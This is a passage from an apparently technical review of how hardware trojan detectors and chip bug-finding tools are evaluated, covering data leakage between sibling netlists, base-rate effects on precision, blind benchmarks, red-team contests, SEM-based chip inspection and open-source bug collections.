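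Changing the threshold would not fix the drop in F1, because average precision, which needs no threshold, also falls. Many trojan gates must therefore now rank below clean ones. Logistic regression raises fewer false alarms in the family holdout than in the circuit holdout, so its F1 is slightly higher there, but its average precision also falls at each step.

### What the models recognize

In the four families with more than one netlist, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in a sibling file. The models use the number of inputs, the distances and the other features rather than the names, and most of these features change little when somebody inserts a trojan elsewhere in the circuit. Training on a sibling therefore gives a model a near copy of almost every clean gate in the test circuit, labeled as clean. The match is not exact, since a gate can keep its name while its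 neighborhood changes.

Copies of clean gates in the training data explain the changes in false positive rate better than the changes in recall. The circuit holdout leaves nearly all the copies in the training data, and the random forest's false positive rate rises only from 0.06% to 0.11%, but its recall drops from 0.854 to 0.574. Recall probably drops because the pooled split puts about nine-tenths of each trojan's own gates into the training data, while the circuit holdout removes them all. The pooled score would then reflect the detector's familiarity with the trojan as well as with the host circuit. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the host, but their experiment does not separate the two effects. When the whole family is held out, the false positive rate nearly triples to 0.31% and recall falls again.

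Results also differ greatly between families. In the family holdout, the three models find 92% to 100% of the trojan gates in s15850 but only 11% to 20% of those in s38584. On RS232, the random forest finds 7%, XGBoost 29% and logistic regression 63%. The random forest's average recall of 39% is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on a sixth host.

### How firm the result is

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with subsets of the features. With only the 13 structural features, the random forest's F1 still falls, from 0.920 to 0.736 on one holdout and 0.544 on the other. Both holdout scores are higher than with all 36 features, so some of the other features may hurt its performance on unfamiliar circuits. With only the seven activity features, neither tree-based model scores an F1 above 0.23.

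They also found that all 30 half-adders in the data, which are small circuits that add two bits, belong to the trojan in one s38584 netlist, so a model could learn that every half-adder is malicious. Removing the half-adder feature changed F1 by at most 0.016, and new random seeds also made little difference.

The results changed more without three netlists that had needed repairs or assumptions about unconnected wires. The random forest's F1 scores became 0.680, 0.523 and 0.358, compared with 0.892, 0.607 and 0.429 for XGBoost. The order of the three tests stayed the same, but the random forest's gap between pooled split and family holdout shrank from 0.454 to 0.322, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

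Both tree-based models scored lower on every family when it was held out, but with only five families, even the direction of this difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the split made no difference, each family would be equally likely to score higher or lower, and the chance that all five would agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value that a two-sided sign test can give for five families, so no result could have reached 0.05. The five results are also not fully independent, since any two of the models trained for them share three training families.

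The netlists also use a single cell library, the catalog of gates from which synthesis builds a circuit. The experiment provides no evidence about industrial designs, other libraries or attackers who adapt to the detector. A pooled score is still useful for a company that checks successive versions of its own design, since it could train on the earlier versions and would want to know how well the detector finds a new trojan in a familiar host.

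### Other tests on unfamiliar circuits

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, which used only five features, also tried all three splits. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.57 on pooled gates to 0.03 in the family holdout, where XGBoost found 17 of 358 trojan gates and the random forest found one. The paper attributes the drop to features such as the distance to the nearest output, whose typical values depend on the size and layout of the whole circuit. The family holdout used the thresholds chosen for pooled gates, so part of the drop may come from a threshold that no longer fits.

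In the circuit holdout, XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.80 on the RS232 netlists but 0.06 on the older academic circuits. The paper takes the 0.80 as a sign that the features capture real trojan traits within one type of circuit. However, holding out the 90-nanometer version of RS232-T1000, for example, leaves its 180-nanometer twin in the training data, and twins usually contain the same trojan. RS232-T1800 is an exception because its 90-nanometer version has no gates labeled as trojan gates, and XGBoost found none of the three trojan gates in its 180-nanometer version. Three gates are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if training on the twins raised the score.

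Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanSAINT*, tested their graph network on 17 netlists under two sets of rules. When trained only on other circuit families, the network had an average recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 15%. Under the "best case" rules, the figures were 98% and 4%. These rules allow sibling circuits in the training data and also use the test circuit itself to set the threshold, so the gain has two sources. Their XGBoost results at the ordinary threshold come closer to isolating the effect of the siblings. Recall was 18% without them and 41% with them.

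Even the stricter rules can leak some information about the test circuit. To test RS232-T1000, Lashen and colleagues used the other RS232 netlists to choose the threshold and to pick the best of six training runs. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the test circuit's whole family out of both steps. It lists eight earlier detectors, six of which were trained on other circuits from the test circuit's family.

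SALTY's recall of 98.47% and false positive rate of 1.86% are the best evidence that learned detectors can work on unfamiliar hosts. The detector describes each wire by a set number of neighboring gates. Mahfuz and colleagues chose seven after comparing three settings on the same 16 netlists used for the final scores, which may have inflated those scores. Recall was 70% with five neighbors, 98% with seven and 91% with ten. Even with ten, SALTY finds a far larger share of the trojan gates than the models of Xiao and colleagues do. A more detailed description of a wire's surroundings may carry over better from one host to another.

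Popryho and colleagues found that graph-based detectors trained on Trust-Hub did not generalize to much larger designs with unfamiliar trojans.

Some papers still use pooled splits. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans* (2024), an earlier paper by the team behind *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, combined 52,737 gates from 15 netlists and drew a random fifth of them as the test set. The paper states this and explains that its subject was explainability. In *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification*, Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman (2026) report a recall of 99.59% and a precision of 99.06% after a 70/15/15 split into training, validation and test data. They do not say whether they kept siblings on the same side of the split. They also report results for 21 whole circuits, but a 15% test set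 would hold only about three, so they must have repeated the split many times or scored gates on which the network had trained.

### When only a few gates are malicious

Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and how common trojans are. If p is the share of gates that belong to a trojan, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) uses an equivalent formula to show how quickly precision falls as malicious items become rarer. With one malicious item for every hundred clean ones, a detector that catches every malicious item and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones has a precision of 50%.

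A hypothetical design has 50,000 gates, 20 of which belong to a trojan. That is 0.04% of the gates, compared with 0.69% in the 16 netlists. The table applies the recall and false positive rates from the experiment by Xiao and colleagues to this design.

| Model | Source of the rates | Trojan gates found | Clean gates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Pooled | 17 | 30 | 36% |
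| Random forest | Family holdout | 8 | 155 | 5% |
| XGBoost | Pooled | 19 | 55 | 25% |
| XGBoost | Family holdout | 11 | 370 | 3% |

The random forest's pooled rates would give a precision of 91% if trojan gates were as common as they are in the benchmark. Making trojan gates rarer lowers precision to 36%, testing on an unfamiliar host circuit lowers it to 47%, and doing both lowers it to 5%.

A precision of 5% may still be useful to an engineer who knows that the design contains a trojan, because they would have to inspect only 163 gates instead of 50,000. Trojan gates connect to one another, so recognizing any of the eight that the random forest flagged would probably lead to the twelve it missed. But the engineer does not know in advance whether there is a trojan, and the random forest would flag about 155 gates in a clean design of the same size, so the number of flags gives almost no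 indication of whether one is present. The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the design, even if the trojan stays the same size. At the same rate, a chip of 10 million gates would produce 31,000 false alarms.

These calculations apply an average false positive rate to a new circuit, and the result can depend heavily on how the average is taken. At SALTY's average of 1.86%, the hypothetical design of 50,000 gates would have about 930 false alarms. Half of the 16 netlists behind that average are RS232 circuits of little more than 200 gates each, where SALTY wrongly flags 3.7% of the clean wires. On the eight larger netlists, its average is about 0.06%, which would mean about 30 false alarms. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a design of this size.

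### When only a few designs are infected

The same arithmetic applies to detectors that judge whole designs. Suppose one design in 10,000 contains a trojan, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million designs, 100 are infected, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean designs, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

Nobody knows the true share of infected designs, yet the value of an alarm depends almost entirely on it.

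| Share of designs with a trojan | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% |

In many tests of whole-design detectors, half or more of the circuits contain a trojan, which puts these tests close to the top row or even above it. Security researchers have long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to network intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers in that field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

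If one design in 10,000 is infected, half of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be real at a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 clean designs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would require testing more than 30,000 clean designs without a false alarm.

Measured false positive rates are far higher. In the Cadence contest, which included 20 clean netlists, the five best teams wrongly flagged 30% of them on average, according to Nader Tehrani and colleagues. Their own rule-based tool, LoRD, recognized all 40 infected netlists and wrongly flagged one clean one. If its false positive rate were really 5% and one design in 10,000 were infected, about one alarm in 500 would be real. But with so few clean netlists, LoRD's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

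An alarm from the hypothetical detector is still useful because it raises the probability of a trojan from 0.01% to nearly 1%. A pass lowers it to about 0.0005%. Whether it makes sense to investigate a hundred clean designs for each infected one depends on how much harm a missed trojan would do. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) therefore has users state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before they compare detectors.

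### What a results table has to include

For readers to compare one detector's scores with another's, a paper needs to give:

- the unit that separates training from test data (gate, circuit or host family), with a list of the files in each family;
- the items that the score counts, such as gates, lines or whole designs, and whether the average gives equal weight to each item, circuit or family;
- the numbers of trojan and clean items in the test data, and how many of each the detector flagged;
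- the threshold, and the data that the researchers used to choose it;
- the result for every host family, next to the average;
- the cell library, and any netlists that the researchers repaired or left out.

Xiao and colleagues recommend that papers on Trust-Hub publish both pooled and family-holdout scores. They also advise keeping every gate's label and raw score so that others can change the threshold or the averaging without retraining the model.

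*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare attacks, and asks researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the number of clean items, because that determines the workload. It warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many attacks. F1 has the same weakness because it includes precision. At the random forest's family-holdout rates, F1 would be about 0.43 for the 16 netlists combined and 0.09 for the hypothetical design with 20 trojan gates. Readers can redo this calculation for any share of trojans from the raw counts, but not from F1 alone.

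## Blind tests with clean circuits and with manufactured chips

Even when a paper reports its test fully, the researchers may have known the answers from the start. An engineer who receives a new design does not know whether it contains a trojan. Blind tests recreate some of this uncertainty by hiding the answers from the people who run the detector. Some hide whether there is a trojan, while others hide only where it is and what it looks like.

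### Hide-and-seek with possibly nothing hidden

*The Seeker's Dilemma* describes trojan detection as hide-and-seek on a graph whose nodes are gates and whose edges are wires. A hider conceals k objects, and a seeker tries to find them in as few guesses as possible. In the ordinary game k is at least 1, but in this version it may be 0, and the seeker does not know its value. In almost all earlier benchmarks, k is known to be 1. The paper also cites game theory research in which planting nothing can be an effective strategy for an attacker, because a defender who wrongly suspects a clean chip damages its vendor's finances and reputation.

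The researchers built a benchmark called Seeker1 from eight small test circuits that date from 1985 and have no memory cells. They planted trojans in some copies, left others clean, and ran them through 18 recipes of ABC, an open-source logic optimization program. Each recipe rearranges the gates without changing what the circuit computes. A circuit can compute the AND of four signals, for example, in either of these ways:

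((a ∧ b) ∧ c) ∧ d  or  (a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ d)

Both versions give the same output for all 16 input combinations, but signal a passes through three gates in the first and two in the second. Features such as the distance to the nearest output can therefore change while the function stays the same. ABC works on the whole circuit after the trojan is in place, so the trojan's gates may also merge with those of the host.

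To test a detector, researchers download the mixed circuits, run the detector on them, and send an outside judge a list of the circuits it flagged. The judge returns statistics on the correct and false alarms and the correct and false passes. Under the proposed rules, judges process submissions once a month and publish the answers after three years. The paper appeared in February 2024, so the answers to Seeker1 are due in early 2027. The paper also proposes that research groups around the world each create and judge their own benchmarks, so that no single judge can favor a particular detector.

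Developers can use the replies to work out which circuits are infected. If a developer flags the same circuits as last time plus one more, and the number of correct alarms rises by one, the added circuit is infected. Monthly rounds slow this process but do not prevent it.

A bigger weakness is that the eight host circuits are public. Restructuring preserves a circuit's function but a working trojan changes it, so a formal equivalence checker could, in principle, find the infected entries by comparing each one with its host. Seeker1 is therefore a fair blind test only for detectors that work without a golden model.

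### What restructuring did to HW2VEC

*The Seeker's Dilemma* includes results for HW2VEC, the toolkit that turns designs into graphs for a neural network. The researchers trained it twice. The first training set had 26 infected and 11 clean designs, mostly communication and encryption circuits from Trust-Hub. The second had the same designs plus 16 more clean ones, apparently two versions of each of the eight hosts.

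The researchers took 100 infected versions of each of the eight hosts, made with the insertion tool from *Trojan Playground*, and ran them all through the 18 recipes, which produced 14,400 restructured circuits with trojans. Running the clean hosts through the same recipes produced 144 clean circuits, and the researchers added 19 more from an unrelated collection.

| | First training set | Second training set |
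|---|---|---|
| Clean share of the training designs | 30% | 51% |
| Original infected circuits detected | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Restructured infected circuits detected | 0% to 80% | 0% to 20% |
| False alarms on restructured clean circuits | More | Fewer |
| False alarms on unrelated clean circuits | Substantial | Substantial |

The ranges cover the different combinations of host and recipe. With the first training set, HW2VEC did much worse on c880, c1355, c2670 and c3540 than on the other four hosts. With the second, it failed on those four and did only slightly better on the rest.

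With 16 extra clean designs in its training data, HW2VEC went from often raising false alarms to missing at least 80% of the restructured trojans. This suggests that it had not learned to recognize trojans in such circuits. If the extra designs were clean copies of the host circuits, the network may have learned to classify anything resembling them as clean, including a copy containing a trojan.

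The near-perfect result on the original circuits is also less impressive than it looks. When the researchers compressed HW2VEC's 200 features into two and plotted them, a straight line could separate the infected originals from the clean ones. The two groups overlapped after ABC had rewritten them, so the difference may have come partly from the way the insertion tool writes netlists.

Restructuring is probably not the only cause of the poor results. HW2VEC with the first training set also had uneven results on circuits from TRIT, the insertion tool on Trust-Hub. It detected 100% of the infected versions of c2670 and 70% of those of c5315, but none of c3540 or c6288. The family holdouts in the previous section showed that a network trained on a few dozen designs of another kind can fail on unfamiliar hosts even without restructuring. The researchers knew which circuits were infected when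 they ran these tests, although they kept all restructured circuits out of the training data.

### One number for misses and false alarms

To compare detectors, *The Seeker's Dilemma* combines both kinds of error in a confidence value:

confidence = (1 − FP) / (1/α + FN)

FP is the share of clean circuits that the detector flags, and FN is the share of infected circuits that it misses. The user chooses α to express how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A military buyer might choose a higher value than a maker of home appliances.

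If α is 10, a detector with 50% false alarms and 5% misses has a confidence of 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 3.33. The table compares it with other hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | FP | FN | Confidence, α = 10 | Confidence, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Few alarms | 0 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.77 |
| Many alarms | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.33 | 0.48 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
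| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of α decides which of the two middle detectors ranks higher, as intended. But a miss counts as α times worse than a false alarm only for a nearly perfect detector. For the detector with many alarms, with α at 10, a small reduction in misses raises the score only about three and a half times as much as an equal reduction in false alarms. The formula also ranks a program that passes everything above one that flags everything, however large α is. It also leaves out how common trojans are, so a high confidence value does not mean that most alarms are real.

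With α at 10, the average values in the paper are 5.55 for RL_HT_DETECT, 3.33 and 1.66 for HW2VEC with its first and second training sets, and 1.31 for DETERRENT. RL_HT_DETECT and DETERRENT generate test patterns and compare a circuit's outputs with those of a golden model, so restructuring does not affect them and they raise no false alarms. Their averages imply that RL_HT_DETECT missed at least 8% of the trojans and DETERRENT at least 66%. RL_HT_DETECT comes from the same research group as the trojans, which may have helped it.

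HW2VEC's averages overstate how well it detects restructured trojans. With the second training set it never detected more than 20% of them, so its confidence on those circuits cannot exceed 1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 1.11. The average of 1.66 must therefore include the original circuits, where it missed almost no trojans.

### Contests with outside attackers

Having strangers plant the trojans also keeps developers from tuning a detector to the answers. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes such a test of FANCI, the program that looks for wires whose inputs barely affect them. At the Embedded Systems Challenge in 2013, teams from several continents hid backdoors in designs they chose. The defenders had never seen some of these designs, and some came without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days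 for all the designs and spent roughly an hour analyzing each by hand.

FANCI detected every stealthy backdoor but missed most of those that were frequently active. One stealthy backdoor was triggered by a 66-bit code. It was easy to notice because each input of a 66-input AND gate has a control value of 2⁻⁶⁵. A backdoor that is active much of the time has no wires with such low control values, but ordinary functional tests are more likely to expose it. Waksman and colleagues therefore recommend using FANCI and functional tests together. FANCI needed more than three days for some of the larger modules, which they could analyze only in part.

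Every submission contained exactly one backdoor, so a defender who had found nothing knew to keep looking. The contest therefore provides little evidence of what defenders would have concluded after an hour of analyzing a clean design. Its result also depended on the attackers, since a year later the DeTrust project produced trojans that evaded FANCI.

The 2025 Cadence contest included clean netlists and kept the answers hidden from the teams. It was one of three problems that year in the CAD Contest at ICCAD, an annual competition in chip design software, and had a first prize of about $2,350. Each program had to decide whether a netlist contained a trojan and, if so, identify the trojan gates. Even the best teams wrongly flagged many of the clean netlists.

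Hidden answers stop teams from tuning a program to particular files, but teams can still tune it to the kind of trojan they expect. *ICCAD 2025 CAD Contest Problem A*, by 熊, 楊 and colleagues, describes a prize-winning graph network whose clean-up rules remove the flag from any gate with no flagged neighbor and from any group of fewer than five flagged gates. These rules reduce false alarms and may suit the contest's trojans well. They would also erase a correct detection of a smaller trojan, such as the one in Trust-Hub's RS232-T1800, which has three labeled gates.

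Some exercises test prevention instead of detection. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometer process against tampering, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimized layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Forty changes in four manufactured chips

All of these tests used design files. *Red team vs. blue team hardware trojan analysis* (Muehlberghuber, Gürkaynak and colleagues, 2013) describes an exercise with a manufactured chip. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues ran a larger exercise with four chips and published the images, design files and software.

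Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed the chips for his doctoral research and had them manufactured at feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. Because nobody could add a trojan to the finished silicon, Moos changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what to look for or where. When a program compares the two, a cell missing from the file produces the same difference as a cell that a factory has added to the chip.

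The layout consists mainly of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a NAND gate or a flip-flop. Filler cells, which contain no logic, close the gaps between them. Puschner, Moos and colleagues state in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public record of the data, that each file contains ten changes. Four replace a logic cell in the file with a filler cell, so that the chip appears to contain added logic. The other six replace a logic cell with a different one of the same size. The 40 changes affect about 0.001% of the cells.

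The search took several steps:

1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. Photograph this layer with a scanning electron microscope in thousands of overlapping images and stitch them together.
3. Align the result with the layout file, correcting for the slight distortion that stitching causes.
4. Cut out a picture of every cell.
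5. Look for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright spots, in cells that the file lists as fillers.
6. Compare every logic cell with a reference picture of its type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
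| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 | 496 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 | 146 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Overall recall was 92.5%, and about 0.015% of the unchanged cells set off an alarm. But changes were so rare that only 37 of the 554 alarms were real, a precision of 7% overall and 2% on the 28-nanometer chip.

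Low precision is less of a problem here than in a search through a netlist. When a netlist search flags a suspicious gate, an engineer has to work out what the gate is for. An alarm in this test concerns a narrower question, such as whether a cell labeled NAND looks like one, which a person can check by comparing two pictures. False alarms caused by debris or dust, which affected 161 cells, should be especially easy to dismiss. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that his team could quickly sort out the false alarms on the three larger chips by hand.

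All four files contained changes, so this test did not include a clean chip either. It still measures false alarms well because nearly all of the cells were unchanged, and a clean chip of the same kind would probably produce almost as many false alarms. The miss rate is much less certain. Three of the six replaced cells were missed, so the true rate for such changes at 28 nanometers could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

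### Time, cost and sampling

Imaging and computing took an average of 40 hours per chip, excluding sample preparation, and the chips were small. At the speed of the 28-nanometer scan, which covered 0.96 square millimeters in 36 hours, one microscope would need about five months for a chip of 100 square millimeters. Becker says a better microscope would cost millions of dollars and considers the method worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

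The examination also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and has to infer the state of the chips that go into products. Becker thinks examining a few randomly selected chips from a production batch would rule out a trojan with high probability. That is reasonable if an attacker altered the masks, because every chip in the batch would then have the same change. But if only 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of three would include an altered chip 3% of the time. A 95% chance of including one would require 299 chips, or about 12,000 hours of work at the study's average.

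### Why a trojan in the design files would pass

The method uses the layout file as its golden model. If a vendor hides a 12-gate trojan in a block of RTL code, the trojan's gates become part of the layout file, and the factory manufactures exactly what the file specifies. The comparison then finds all 12 cells that the file lists, each of the right type, and reports no difference, however good the images are.

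Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, so their recall of 92.5% applies only to attack model B, in which the foundry is the only untrusted party. It does not cover trojans inserted before the layout file is finished, whether by a malicious block vendor, a rogue employee of the design house or a compromised design tool. A buyer who distrusts both the vendor and the foundry would have to inspect the design as well as the chip.

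The test also covers only the area of the standard cells, and its images show only the lowest layer. They would probably not reveal a change made at the factory to the wiring above that layer if all the cells stayed in place.

### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and algorithms to help with the three missed changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the same images to find out how much of the problem comes from the images and how much from the cells.

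They represent each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To suppress noise, they align up to 50 pictures of the same type and keep only the vias that appear in most of them. The similarity of two types is the share of their vias that match. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them match, the similarity is 0.75. They compare only cells of equal width that do different things, since these are the ones an attacker could usefully swap.

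| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed, 2023 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Replaced cells missed, 2026 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, 2026 method | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 28-nanometer cells remain more alike even after averaging removes most of the noise, so better images alone would not solve the problem. Most of the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart at smaller sizes, but they had only one 28-nanometer library and nothing smaller.

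Their new method found all 24 replaced cells. They write that it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own counts show a reduction on only two and a small rise, from 11 to 16, on the 40-nanometer chip. On the 65-nanometer chip, the program mistook bright spots in the images for vias, which caused more than 5,000 false alarms. The new result is also weaker evidence than the original because the test was not blind in the same sense. Moos and Becker took part in both studies, and pictures of the changed cells had been public since the first study.

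The 2023 test replaced cells at random, which usually swaps two that look quite different. An informed attacker would choose two that look the same. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar pairs, their method missed a very large share of those between the five identical pairs at 28 nanometers. They also designed, but did not manufacture, working trojans that the imaging method would be unlikely to reveal. The original recall of 92.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the method would detect changes made by an attacker who knows how the inspection works.

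A designer can remove most of this advantage before manufacturing. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. This increased the area of a 28-nanometer processor by 0.013%, its power consumption by 0.022% and its delay by 0.047%. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the nine types, but only in place of a cell that looks different, so the inspection would have a good chance of finding it.

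## How accidental chip bugs are used to test bug-finding tools

Every chip design mistake that somebody finds and corrects gives researchers another known flaw on which to test bug-finding tools. Ah-kiow and Tan (2024), in *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, distinguish trojans, which somebody introduces deliberately, from bugs, which are errors. An accidental bug can still let an attacker in, and many bug-finding tools look specifically for security holes. Researchers test these tools on contest designs with planted bugs, real bugs from the records of open-source projects, and automatically injected bugs.

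### Contest designs with planted bugs

HACK@DAC is a bug-hunting contest connected with the Design Automation Conference, a yearly meeting on chip design. *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest, which had 54 teams, seven of them from industry. The organizers used two open-source systems-on-chip, Pulpino and the more complex PULPissimo. A system-on-chip combines a processor with memory and connections to other devices.

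The organizers added security features, such as a password lock on the debugging port and an encryption unit. They then planted bugs in the new features and in existing parts. They modeled many on entries in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities, and others on errors that security engineers at Intel had found and fixed before production. Errors fixed before production rarely become public, so few other collections include them.

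One planted bug makes the debugging port check only 31 of the 32 bits of its password, so two passwords open the port instead of one. A tester who tried random passwords would hit the incorrect password that works about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so an error in a single comparison can be as hard to activate by chance as a trojan triggered by a 32-bit pattern.

The teams knew the security goals and the attacker's assumed abilities. They had two months for Pulpino and eight hours for PULPissimo. Most relied on reading the code and running simulations. Dessouky and colleagues then tried to detect the PULPissimo bugs with JasperGold, a commercial formal verification tool that tries to prove that a design always satisfies a stated property. The published results cover 31 bugs, ten of which were in the design before the organizers changed it.

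| | Planted bugs | Bugs already present | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Found by the teams | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Found by formal verification | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The teams' much higher success rate on the original bugs than on the planted ones is misleading, because Dessouky and colleagues learned of the original bugs from the contestants' reports. An original bug that every team missed could not get into the table. The table marks one original bug as missed, but this is probably a mistake, because the text credits a team with finding it. The text also credits that team with finding a planted bug that the table marks as missed. With both corrections, the teams found 11 of the 21 planted bugs and all ten original bugs.

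The formal verification result is a best case, because Dessouky and colleagues knew each bug in advance and chose properties to expose it. Even so, they could write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs. One of the five bugs that neither approach found involves an encryption key in unprotected memory. Whether the key is safe depends on how the chip's firmware sets the access rules, so it is impossible to tell from the RTL code alone whether there is a bug.

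Some of the teams' misses may be due more to the contest's setup than to the difficulty of the bugs. The teams had only eight hours to examine a whole system-on-chip, and they looked first at obvious targets such as the debugging port. The organizers had also planted several bugs in the same password checker, and Dessouky and colleagues think these made one another harder to find.

Researchers have kept using the contest designs since the contests ended. Those from 2018, 2019 and 2021 are public, and *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) lists them among its references. *FLAG* (2023) took bugs from three modules of the 2021 design to test a tool that uses a language model to find suspicious lines of code. As with Trust-Hub, reuse makes results easier to compare but gives developers time to learn where the flaws are.

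### Bugs from the records of open projects

Open-source projects keep a public history of their errors. On GitHub, where most of them are hosted, a user or developer describes a problem in an "issue", and somebody proposes a correction in a "pull request". The version before the correction contains the bug, and the version after it serves as the clean copy.

Ah-kiow and Tan began with ten open-source projects based on RISC-V, a free processor instruction set. Four did not label their issues well enough to pick out RTL bugs. The other six had 407 RTL bugs, 235 of them in OpenTitan, a security chip that checks whether a device is running genuine software. Ah-kiow and Tan studied only the OpenTitan bugs, and dropped 65 because they could not find the fix or the report did not clearly concern a design error.

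They judged 90 of the remaining 170 bugs (53%) to affect security. In *Exploitable Bugs in Hardware Designs*, Sturton (2017) reported a lower share, 25 of 185 patches and bug reports (14%), for the OR1200, an older open-source processor. Much of the difference is probably because OpenTitan is a security chip, where an ordinary error is more likely to expose something that needs protection.

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used stricter conditions and selected 417 bugs from more than 30,000 pull requests in six projects. Each bug has a written report, a fix that the project accepted, and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Most of the discarded pull requests probably did not fix design bugs, since many changed only documents or build scripts.

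HWE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can fix a bug when given a description of it and the project's files. The best of seven agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fixed 295 of the 417 bugs, or 70.7%. This score is weak evidence of how many of the bugs the agent would have found without the descriptions.

A third collection, from *LLM4SecHW* (2024), is larger but less carefully checked. It has more than 11,000 design files from projects such as OpenTitan and the processors CVA6 and Ibex, each in a version before and after a correction. There are fewer corrections than files, because one correction often changes several files. *LLM4SecHW* used the collection to train a language model to locate and repair bugs.

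| Collection | Starting material | Kept | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ah-kiow and Tan | 235 OpenTitan bug reports | 170 bugs | Closed report with a correction that could be found |
| Cui and colleagues | Over 30,000 pull requests | 417 bugs | Accepted correction, linked report and a test that shows the bug |
| *LLM4SecHW* | Version histories of open projects | Over 11,000 files | A version before and after the correction |

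OpenTitan supplies 245 of the 417 bugs in HWE-Bench (59%), so an overall score depends mostly on one project with unusually good records. The best agent fixed 64% of the OpenTitan bugs but 97% of those in CVA6. OpenTitan also has almost the same share of the RTL bugs that Ah-kiow and Tan counted.

### How a bug becomes known

A bug can enter such a collection only after someone notices it. Sometimes a project's own test fails, and a developer traces the failure to a line of code. Other times, a user or outside researcher sees a chip or simulation behave wrongly and files a report. For a finished commercial chip, the first public sign of a bug may be a correction published by the manufacturer, called an erratum, or an entry in the CVE catalog.

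Each of these routes favors bugs with visible effects. A bug that crashes the processor in a common program will probably be found within days, while one that occurs only when a buffer is full and a rare instruction runs at the same moment may stay in the design for years. People who assemble bug collections then filter the bugs further. Cui and colleagues prioritized bugs that came with strong clues for reproducing them and that they expected to simulate with little computation. Requiring a test for each bug also excludes any that nobody could reproduce.

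A hypothetical design with 100 bugs, half of them easy to notice and half hard, shows how this affects a score.

| | Bugs | Already known | Still unknown | Share a new tool finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 5 | 80% |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 45 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

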